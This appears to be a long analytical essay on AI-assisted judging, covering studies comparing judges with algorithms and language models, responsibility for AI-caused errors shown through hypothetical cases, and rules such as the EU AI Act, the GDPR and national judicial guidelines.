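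Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too broad for courts today. Most of the evidence for it concerns prediction tools, and much comes from laypeople. More recent studies have found that some judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations and that law students catch most of an AI assistant's mistakes. But Green is right that the institution should bear the burden of proof. Before a court relies on human review as a safeguard, it should find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

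Over-reliance is a particular concern when the judge is the only reviewer. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers what happens if courts make judges responsible for overseeing the tools they use, which means deciding each time whether to override, disregard or defer to the output. A judge who relies too much on a tool would then also be responsible for noticing that over-reliance.

### The case for giving the tool more influence

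There are, however, good reasons to want a judge's own view to count for less in some decisions. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) reviews research that has found bias in how judges set bail, assess witnesses and choose sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add "noise", meaning the effect of factors such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanor that give the judge little or no useful information. A defendant who goes to jail because the judge was tired has little reason to value human control.

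Better predictions could spare many people from jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared bail judges with an algorithm that predicts what defendants would do if released. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done, so the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the researchers could see from lenient judges' records how people behave when released, including those a strict judge would have jailed.

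In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In a city that jails 1,000 people before trial, the second figure would mean that up to 419 of them could be released. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

These are the largest simulated gains, and courts would get them only if they acted on the algorithm's predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice. Judges may also care about something the algorithm does not predict. But if the simulation is even roughly right, leaving bail to a judge's discretion keeps some people in jail unnecessarily.

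Language models also apply the law well. In the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether an earlier decision supported the conviction. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did about 40% of the judges given that version. Over the whole experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite.

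There were only 31 judges, and war crimes are not their usual work. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, therefore repeated the exercise with an ordinary car accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000, and the judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. In some versions, the rule was to use the law of the place where the accident happened, while in others a looser standard pointed to the state where both people lived.

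GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and only older models did slightly worse. Sympathy did not explain the judges' choices.

This is strong evidence that current models can apply a known rule to known facts more consistently than many judges do. But both experiments supplied the facts, through a statement of agreed facts in the war crimes file and a previous judge's findings in the accident case. The Halden draft goes wrong earlier, when the model summarizes the facts. A model that applied clause 14 perfectly would still dismiss the claim if its summary said that Halden had never given notice.

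### Does accuracy settle who should decide?

Posner and Saran are not sure that following the law every time makes a better judge. The law students in the war crimes experiment also followed precedent more than the judges did, and few people would want them as judges. When the law is a loose standard, a ruling that counts as an error in the experiment may be a legitimate use of discretion. Legal realists, who hold that judges also respond to policy and morality, argue that some departures from formal rules help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. If they are right, a model that never departed from those rules could do harm.

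This defense works better for some departures than for others. A judge who reads clause 14 generously because both companies treated the email as a complaint about delay is interpreting the contract. But if a judge picks the wrong state's law in half of all simple accident cases, those choices probably don't develop the law.

Accuracy also requires a standard that people agree on. Bail decisions have one, but however good the predictions are, a court must still choose how much risk justifies jailing someone. If careful judges would split evenly on whether Halden's email counted as notice, a model that always gave the same answer would be more consistent than they are, but nobody could show that it was more accurate.

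Some objections to machine decisions would remain even if the machine were always right. Peluso Lopes draws on research in which people who lost in court accepted the result more readily if they thought the procedure was fair. They wanted a chance to put their case, neutrality, respectful treatment and an authority that was trying to be fair. A machine might be neutral, but it is harder to see how it could try to be fair. Winter adds concerns about equal treatment, transparency and the independence of judges.

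Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about whether people have a right to a human decision. Green cites Binns, who argues that justice in individual cases requires human judgment when the questions are ethical or depend on context. Green also cites Huq, who doubts that a general right to a human decision would be wise. These positions are compatible if the right depends on the kind of decision. Accuracy would then be a strong reason to let an algorithm guide predictions about missed court dates, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what two companies meant by "notice" in a contract.

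### Does a human reviewer make the decision seem fair?

If fairness depends partly on how people see the procedure, researchers can study it by asking them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a human reviewer would help. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who saw an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say.

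Participants again rated decisions by the algorithm alone as less fair, but adding a human reviewer removed the difference, even when the review was brief. The University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research, explains that some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly.

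A human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The experiments do not establish why, but one possibility is that people who expect unfair treatment from human judges are less reassured by the presence of one. This would fit the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier analysis of the first experiment alone, which found that Black participants saw a smaller difference between human and robot courts to begin with.

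The main result suggests that courts can use algorithms without losing public confidence as long as a judge reviews the output. Chen and colleagues warn that if people respond to the presence of a reviewer but not to how carefully the reviewer works, a court can make a flawed algorithm seem fair by adding a nominal check, which they call "human-washing".

The participants judged descriptions of other people's cases, and someone who had just lost their own might care much more about how long the judge spent on it. But the finding weakens one common defense of human review, that the public would object if it became an empty formality. It also gives a busy court little reason to do more than a minimal review. If a thorough review takes two hours and a brief one takes five minutes, and the public considers both fair, the court can save nearly two hours per case without losing public confidence.

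Public confidence is therefore poor evidence that judges are in control. If Judge Lind spent five minutes on the Halden draft and signed it, people who read about the case might well think the procedure was fair, even though nobody had decided whether the email counted as notice.

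## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted ruling is wrong?

When a court uses software to help prepare a ruling, the losing party may find that many people contributed to a mistake and none has to pay for it, even though the judge who signed the ruling seems to be responsible.

Suppose a food supplier called Corvin sues Ada Brun, a restaurant owner, for €60,000 in unpaid invoices. The law gives suppliers three years to sue, and nobody disputes that Corvin waited four. The court can apply this time limit only if the defendant raises it, which Brun's lawyer does in one paragraph of a 40-page defense. A clerk has the court's AI system summarize the file. The summary covers Brun's complaints about the food and the price but leaves out the time limit. The court sends the summary to both sides' lawyers for comment, and neither replies. Judge Lind rejects the two arguments she has read about and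 orders Brun to pay, although Brun should have won because Corvin sued too late.

Asking who is responsible for this can mean four things:

- Moral blame: who behaved badly, given what they knew and could do?
- Legal liability: whom can a court punish or order to pay?
- The duty to explain: who must tell Brun why the ruling ignored her best argument?
- The duty to repair: who must correct the ruling or cover her losses?

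The answers can differ. An appeal court can correct the ruling without blaming anyone. Judge Lind could deserve blame and still be immune from a lawsuit. The vendor might owe the court a refund under its contract but owe Brun nothing.

### Does AI leave nobody to blame?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible while a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This is fair because the manual tells the operator what to expect. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias argues that fair blame requires knowledge of the facts and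 control over the outcome, and that with learning machines there may be no one with enough of either.

This only partly describes Brun's case. No one could have predicted that the system would drop that particular paragraph, but everyone involved could have known that summaries sometimes leave things out, and Judge Lind could have read the defense. Matthias considers having a human expert check a machine's output and take responsibility for it, but rejects the idea because the program in the example, which diagnoses lung cancer, is meant for places that have no expert. A court does have an expert, but it buys the software because the judge is short of time. If Judge Lind's caseload leaves her unable to read the pleadings, some of the blame shifts from her to whoever set the caseload.

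Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI makes too many people responsible, not too few. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A truck driver who hits a child through bad luck is not to blame, but still owes the parents an explanation. By the same test, the judge, the clerk and the software's makers may all owe Brun an explanation, though it is difficult to get one from so many people.

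This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI errors leave victims with nobody to ask. But Matthias's gap is mainly about blame, and Kiener's answer is a duty to explain, so both could be right. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes a more skeptical argument by Tigard, that there is no gap if we can trace a harm to people, and that it is a mistake to demand a culprit if we can't. Even if Tigard is right, Brun still has a €60,000 bill. Someone may have to compensate for a loss that was nobody's fault, and Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

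Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that large organizations had this problem long before machine learning. When many people each contribute a little to a bad result, each may have a reasonable excuse. This "problem of many hands" fits Brun's case better than machine unpredictability does, because each person could have caught the error but could also assume that someone else would.

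### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people who take too much of the blame when a complex system fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had indeed shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filter that set off the accident.

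Elish also cites a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. The rule stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over much of the flying. A rule that holds the judge alone responsible for an AI-assisted ruling could become unfair in the same way if software does more of the work.

The person nearest the error is sometimes at fault. Judge Lind had the defense in her file and knew where to look, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked information. Elish accepts that not every system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame, not the technicians. Elish studies how the public assigns blame, not who is legally liable. Judges are usually better protected from lawsuits than the people who work for them,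 so in a court the crumple zone may be a clerk or an intern. Both US federal judges who withdrew faulty rulings in 2025 traced the errors to junior staff.

Judges who blame software may get slightly less sympathy than judges who blame a clerk. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice, and shifted more responsibility to the adviser when it was a human than when it was an AI. But the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the experiment was not about courts.

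### Two conditions for human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. They write mainly about weapons but intend their two conditions for meaningful human control to apply more widely.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons and the facts that matter. One example of failure is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed accurate, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Brun's court could run a similar test by having the system summarize her file twice, with and without the limitation paragraph. If the two summaries are the same, the system is not tracking a fact that decides the case.

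The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Naming a responsible person does not meet this condition. If nobody told Judge Lind that the system sometimes drops defenses, she may not understand it well enough to meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check whether the system lets them do their duty.

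Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons do not always favor one answer. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinetist may have good reasons for each, though neither is better and the two are not exactly equal. Whether Halden's email counted as notice may be a similar question. One draft could allow the claim and another dismiss it, and both could respond properly to the reasons, so the tracking condition does not determine which one the system should write. The objection does not apply to Brun's case, because the dates settle the matter.

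Stricter design can also weaken the responsibility it is meant to protect. *Don't blame me* (2026) points out that limiting a human overseer's options may make decisions safer but undermine the overseer's genuine moral responsibility, which was the reason for having an overseer. If the court's software blocked every outcome it classified as unsafe, Judge Lind might make fewer mistakes but also be less responsible for the rulings.

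### What each person could have done about Brun's case

The last column describes what is typical, because liability rules vary between countries.

| Who | Could know | Could have prevented the error by | Can be made to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | That summaries omit things, and what the defense said | Reading the defense | The ruling, through appeal and sometimes discipline |
| Clerk | Whether anyone had compared the summary with the pleadings | Comparing them | Careless work, to the judge or the court as employer |
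| Court administration | How often the system drops arguments, and how much time judges have | Testing for omissions, and setting caseloads that leave time to read | Its choice of system, to the government and the public |
| Vendor | How the product performs on long files | Making the software list every defense with a page number | Defects, mainly to the court under the contract |
| Model developer | That the model tends to omit details, but nothing about this file | Improving the model and documenting its limits | What it promised the vendor, and possibly a defective product |
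| Brun's lawyer | That the defense existed and the summary left it out | Replying to the court | Negligence, to Brun and the professional regulator |

Judge Lind was the last person who could have prevented the error, and she had a duty to decide the case on what the parties had argued. Unless her workload made it impossible to read a 40-page defense, she deserves a good deal of the blame. This does not excuse anyone else, because two people who could each have prevented a harm can both be fully at fault.

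The court administration and the vendor can see patterns that a judge can't. Suppose the system omits a defense in one case in 200. A judge with 500 cases a year would have two or three such errors, and even if she caught them all, they would look like isolated slips. A court system with 100,000 cases would have about 500. Only someone who collects the errors can tell that the product has a defect, so an administration that never counts them is partly responsible for not knowing about the defect.

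Brun is least likely to recover anything from the model developer. She has no contract with the company, which would point out that the vendor chose how to use the model and that a judge was supposed to check the output. She could argue that the product was defective, but the law on this is unsettled. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports on a New York lawsuit that arose after a lawyer filed a brief with AI-generated errors and was referred for discipline. The judge dismissed the claims against court officials because they were immune and declined to hear the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI, leaving open whether a developer can be liable.

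Brun's lawyer could have caught the error most easily, because anyone who remembered writing the limitation paragraph would have noticed that the summary lacked it. The lawyer may well have been negligent. But Brun had already raised the defense in the proper document, and it would be unfair for the court to treat the lawyer's silence about the court's own summary as giving up the argument. If it did, parties would have to pay lawyers to check the court's software, and people without lawyers would have to check it themselves.

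### Can a litigant sue the judge?

Brun could not recover her losses from the judge in an American court, even if she proved that the judge had left the whole decision to AI. On August 12, 2026, a federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a lawsuit against state judge Mari Parlade. According to FindLaw, the plaintiff was a California lawyer who represented himself and claimed that Parlade had used AI to decide motions in his family court case.

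US judges are immune from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) quotes the court's answer. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether it is a normal function of a judge, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge, and this ruling concerned Phillips's case. Whether an act is judicial depends on the kind of act it is, regardless of how the judge reached the decision.

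The court only assumed that the allegation was true, so the case does not show that a judge really did this. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. The court also did not say that judges may use AI in this way.

Phillips's argument has some force. Immunity exists so that judges can follow their own judgment without fear of being sued, and a judge who merely forwards a machine's answer isn't exercising judgment. But a court could only establish that a judge had done this by investigating how the judge reached the decision. If courts allowed this, every losing party could allege that the judge had used AI and demand an investigation. The ruling is therefore defensible as long as litigants have other ways to correct the mistake.

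### Chinese judges' personal liability

China puts much more of the formal responsibility on the individual judge. The Supreme People's Court's 2015 opinions on judicial responsibility make judges answerable for life for the quality of their cases. Judges face discipline if they deliberately break the law in handling a case, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong ruling with serious consequences. A reversal alone does not justify discipline. The opinions protect judges who can reasonably explain a different reading of the law or of disputed evidence, and judges whose cases come out differently because of new evidence.

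The court's 2022 opinions on AI keep this arrangement, so a Chinese judge in Brun's case could not use the software as an excuse. Whether failing to read a defense is gross negligence would depend on the circumstances, but it seems much closer to negligence than to a reasonable difference of opinion.

Lifelong liability should encourage judges to read their files. It could also make them defer more to software, because a judge questioned years later can defend a recommended sentence by pointing to similar cases, but can defend a departure only with their own reasons. Elish's concern about pilots also applies here, because a rule that focuses on the judge may leave out court leaders, who have the most control over how judges work. They choose the software, set the caseload and respond to deviation warnings.

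### *State v. Loomis* and secret scoring methods

It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a score that nobody in court can explain. In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis objected that COMPAS, the tool used at his sentencing, was a trade secret. Its maker, Northpointe, did not disclose how it weighed the answers and records behind the score. Loomis argued that he could not check the calculation, and that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

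The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument because Loomis could see the answers and records that COMPAS had used, correct any that were wrong, and dispute the score itself. But the court required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to include a written warning to judges that the method is secret, that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

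Checking the inputs would not reveal a mistake in how the tool weighs them. Suppose a tool adds three points for an early first arrest when the data justify only one. A defendant could confirm that the arrest date was correct and never learn that the score was too high. The warning doesn't help much either, because it calls for caution but includes no guidance on how far judges should discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

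Kozlovski gives a similar example in which a manager named Herbert rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased, but Herbert has good reason to trust it and can't see how it produces its recommendations. He is not to blame for the discrimination and can't explain it either, so he becomes a messenger for the system. A judge who relies on a secret score is in much the same position, but Judge Lind is not, because she could have compared the summary with the defense.

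Public bodies have a special duty to explain their decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn of a gap in public accountability when AI shifts discretion to technical experts, often in private companies, whose work is harder for the public to examine. The *Loomis* court left the most important part of the explanation with such a company, Northpointe. It could have required Northpointe to disclose its method to the defense under a confidentiality order, which would have protected the trade secret from competitors.

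### Appeal and discipline

Reason points out that complaints like Phillips's can still go to a state appeal court or a disciplinary body. Brun would have a strong appeal, because the limitation defense is in the record and the ruling never mentions it. But she would have to pay for the appeal first, and many people who lose a case can't afford one.

The Mississippi case in which a clerk used AI to draft an order shows the uses and limits of an appeal. In October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit canceled the judge's later injunction, partly because of what it called "extraordinarily grave errors", and reassigned the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that even the corrected version of the first order cited a case that does not exist. The appeals court did not sanction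 the judge, although lawyers who file invented citations can face fines. The court also did not decide whether the Mississippi law was constitutional, so the parties still had no answer 15 months after the first order.

The state had trouble keeping a record of the mistake. The district court removed the original order from the docket, backdated the replacement and refused a request to restore the first version, calling the inaccuracies "clerical". The appeals court could read the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Judge Wingate explained the clerk's use of AI only after a senator asked about it. A litigant without a lawyer would probably not have saved the order or known whom to ask.

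Appeal courts can also comment on judges' use of AI more generally. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026) reports that after a trial judge told a newspaper about using AI in an election law case, the Fifth Circuit in February repeated a senator's statement that AI must not replace legal judgment.

Discipline applies to the judge rather than to the ruling. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes a bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November 2026. The bill would make it misconduct for a New York judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist. The state's judicial conduct commission would consider how much the judge was to blame and whether the fabricated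 authority affected the outcome. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session.

As described, the bill would not cover Brun's case, because every authority in her ruling could be real. Under the bill, a judge who cited one invented case in support of a correct result might face an investigation, but Judge Lind, whose mistake cost Brun €60,000, would not. Even if the commission disciplined Judge Lind, Brun would not get her money back.

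A court could compensate people for such losses without deciding who was at fault. Suppose its AI system causes five serious errors in 10,000 cases, and each costs the losing party €20,000 in legal fees and other losses before an appeal corrects the error. Full compensation would cost €100,000, or €10 per case. This is small compared with the value of the time the software saves, and paying it would give the court a financial reason to count errors. Compensation would not help people who never discover what the AI summary left out.

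### When people have to prove the computer wrong

In two scandals that did not involve conversational AI, institutions trusted a computer's output and left individuals to disprove it. Britain's Post Office used accounting software, and Australia's Robodebt scheme used data matching and simple arithmetic.

The Post Office introduced the software, called Horizon, around 2000. It sometimes wrongly showed that money was missing from branches. The Post Office demanded the money from the people who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu, the software's supplier, held most of that evidence.

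In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and failed to disclose them. The Post Office had treated every shortfall as a real loss, in effect trying to make defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

Software that is usually right can still be poor evidence in a particular case. Suppose money goes missing from 10 of 10,000 branches, and the software reports those 10 shortfalls along with 10 false ones. It is correct for 99.9% of branches, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A court that knows only the 99.9% figure could confidently convict ten innocent people.

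The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme often took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. Averaging their annual income of A$26,000 gave A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden that amount in each fortnight on benefits, although they had reported everything correctly. The government told people to explain such differences, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

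In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that averaged income was not enough to establish the debt in that case. The government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people under its debt-recovery scheme. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Officials in both scandals had the authority to question the computer's output, but they mostly left that to the people accused because of it, who had much less information. Brun is in a better position than the people who ran post offices, because she can prove the summary wrong with a document from her own file. Loomis's position was closer to theirs, because the company that made the tool owned the information he needed.

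## What do laws and court rules require?

Rules could in principle prevent errors like the one in Brun's case before anyone has to appeal. Nearly all rules on judicial AI leave the decision to a human. Some require only that a human sign the ruling, while others also govern how that person reaches it. A signature requirement alone would not have helped Brun, because Judge Lind signed the ruling.

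### The EU AI Act

Most obligations in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a specific case. The system that summarized the Halden file, chose the precedents and drafted the dismissal does all of this. Software that only anonymizes judgments or handles office administration does not count as high-risk.

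Article 6(3) exempts systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also have a limited role, such as improving work that a person has already finished or preparing for a human assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt, so risk assessment tools for defendants remain high-risk.

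A summary like the one in the Halden case can easily influence the outcome. A search function that finds every email about delivery dates is therefore a much better candidate for the Act's exception for preparatory tasks than a summary that replaces the file. The vendor of a summary tool would probably still call it preparatory, since the Act's preamble lists file handling, including indexing, searching and processing text, as an example. Courts have not had to settle this, because the provisions do not apply yet.

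The vendor makes the first assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires a vendor that relies on the exception to document its reasons before selling the system and to register the system in a public database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons.

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III also depends on the use its provider intends. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a tool for deciding lawsuits, so a judge's access to it does not by itself make it high-risk. But under Article 25, anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's obligations. A court that adopted a general chatbot for legal analysis could therefore have to meet obligations designed for software companies.

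### Oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to rely too much on the output.

Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator doubted their monitoring aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider could probably satisfy this part of Article 14 with a clear warning, links to the source documents and an easy way to reject a draft. These would help, but Judge Lind could still sign the Halden draft without opening the file.

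The court would be what the Act calls a deployer, an organization that uses the system. Article 26 requires deployers to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them
- inform people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

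Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

The Act does not define "support". A judge with 2.4 hours per case has the authority to reject a draft but may not have the time. If support includes enough time to read the file, the Act regulates how judges reach decisions, but if a help desk is enough, it mostly regulates the software.

Enforcement against courts will also be limited. Regulators are not allowed to interfere with judges' work on cases, and each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

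### When the AI Act's obligations apply

None of these high-risk obligations apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the date for the uses in Annex III is now 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules, Article 14 and the deployer's duties.

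The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for the changes, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

Courts that already use AI may have longer to comply. Under the 2024 text, a system in use before the start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

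One relevant duty, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025, but the amendments weakened it. Organizations originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, whereas now they must take measures to support its development. Under the AI Act, a European court could therefore use a system like Judge Lind's today if it offered its judges some training.

### Is a draft an automated decision?

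The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to courts in civil cases. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws with suitable safeguards. The GDPR protects only individuals, so Brun could invoke it but Halden, a company, could not.

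A judge's signature seems to take a ruling outside Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions, but a December 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice makes this less certain. The case involved a person who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

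The same argument could apply to a draft ruling. If judges nearly always issue what the software writes, the real decision comes before the signature, as it did with the loan. EU data protection authorities also advise that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Judge Lind had both, but signing a draft after reading a two-page summary was probably no more than a token gesture.

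However, part of the court's reasoning does not apply well to judges. The court worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to unless producing the score counted as a decision. A litigant already has a right to reasons from the judge and usually to an appeal. Judges also have a legal duty to decide for themselves, whereas a lender may adopt a credit agency's opinion.

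Proving that a judge drew strongly on a draft would also be hard. As in the Dane County trial, a high rate of agreement is not by itself evidence of deference, and Brun would have no record of what the judge read. Data protection authorities have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

The *SCHUFA* reasoning therefore fits much better with a risk score that nearly always determines bail than with a draft that a judge has checked against the file. A draft that a judge signs without reading falls somewhere in between. It is probably the best case for extending the judgment, but a litigant could rarely prove that the judge hadn't read the draft.

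### Five sets of rules for judges

Court rules address judges more directly. The four main levels of court in Quebec adopted joint guidelines on 31 August 2026, after a report that a judgment had cited nonexistent precedents. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* contains the full text. The US federal judiciary has had interim guidance since July 2025 but has not published it. Its contents are known mainly from a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025).

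Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615 in 2025. Pakistan's Supreme Court discussed AI in a judgment on a rent dispute. Dawn's *Landmark SC ruling calls for regulated AI role in courts* (2025) and Abbasi's *Pakistan’s top court urges AI guidelines to improve judicial efficiency* describe that judgment. The table compares these four with the English guidance.

| | Quebec | US federal courts | England and Wales | Brazil | Pakistan |
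|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks allowed | Language corrections (not in draft judgments), chronologies, descriptive summaries, searches in chosen documents | Cautious use in general; each court may define tasks | Summaries, presentations, administration | Drafting support on the judge's instructions | Legal research, drafting support, assigning cases |
| Tasks forbidden or discouraged | Legal reasoning, weighing evidence, choosing the outcome, writing reasons | Delegating core judicial functions | Legal analysis, research the judge can't verify | Decisions without a judge's review; predicting crime from personality traits | Replacing the judge's reasoning |
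| Verification | All output, against the original source | All output, independently | All output; judges must also read the underlying documents | The judge reviews and finalizes the text | "Trust-but-verify", including all references |
| Disclosure to parties | Not required | Users should consider it | Not generally required | The judge may mention it in the ruling | None reported |
| Logging | Optional personal record | None in the letter | None | Automatic, in the court's internal system | None reported |
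| Sanction | None | None in the letter | None | None specific to judges; courts must drop tools with incurable bias | None reported |

Only Brazil's resolution binds courts in the ordinary sense. The Quebec guidelines are recommendations, and in the Pakistani judgment the court asked two national bodies to write guidelines. Judges who ignore any of these rules can still face ordinary discipline or be reversed on appeal.

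### Who signs, or how the judge decides?

Quebec's guidelines go furthest in regulating how a judge reaches a decision. They advise against using AI to determine the outcome, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. Judge Lind should therefore never have received the Halden draft. Lee writes that judges may use AI to polish text they have already written, but the guidelines exclude draft judgments even from this.

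The guidelines also allow software to report what a document contains, in what order and who wrote it, but only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. The Halden summary went wrong because software made that kind of decision. But the rule is very hard to follow, because nobody can reduce 900 pages to two without deciding what is relevant. Taken literally, the guidelines allow a summary of the production manager's email but not of the whole file.

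An annex contains an eight-step checklist. One step is to check whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its text as a starting point for the reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. This directly addresses anchoring. The annex is the part most relevant to over-reliance, but it is optional and has no legal force.

Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports a lawyer's criticism that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining proper use. This is a little harsh, since their checklist helps judges assess a planned use, but it contains few worked examples. Vernier's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the Canadian Judicial Council has since updated its own guidelines, dividing uses into permitted, limited and forbidden.

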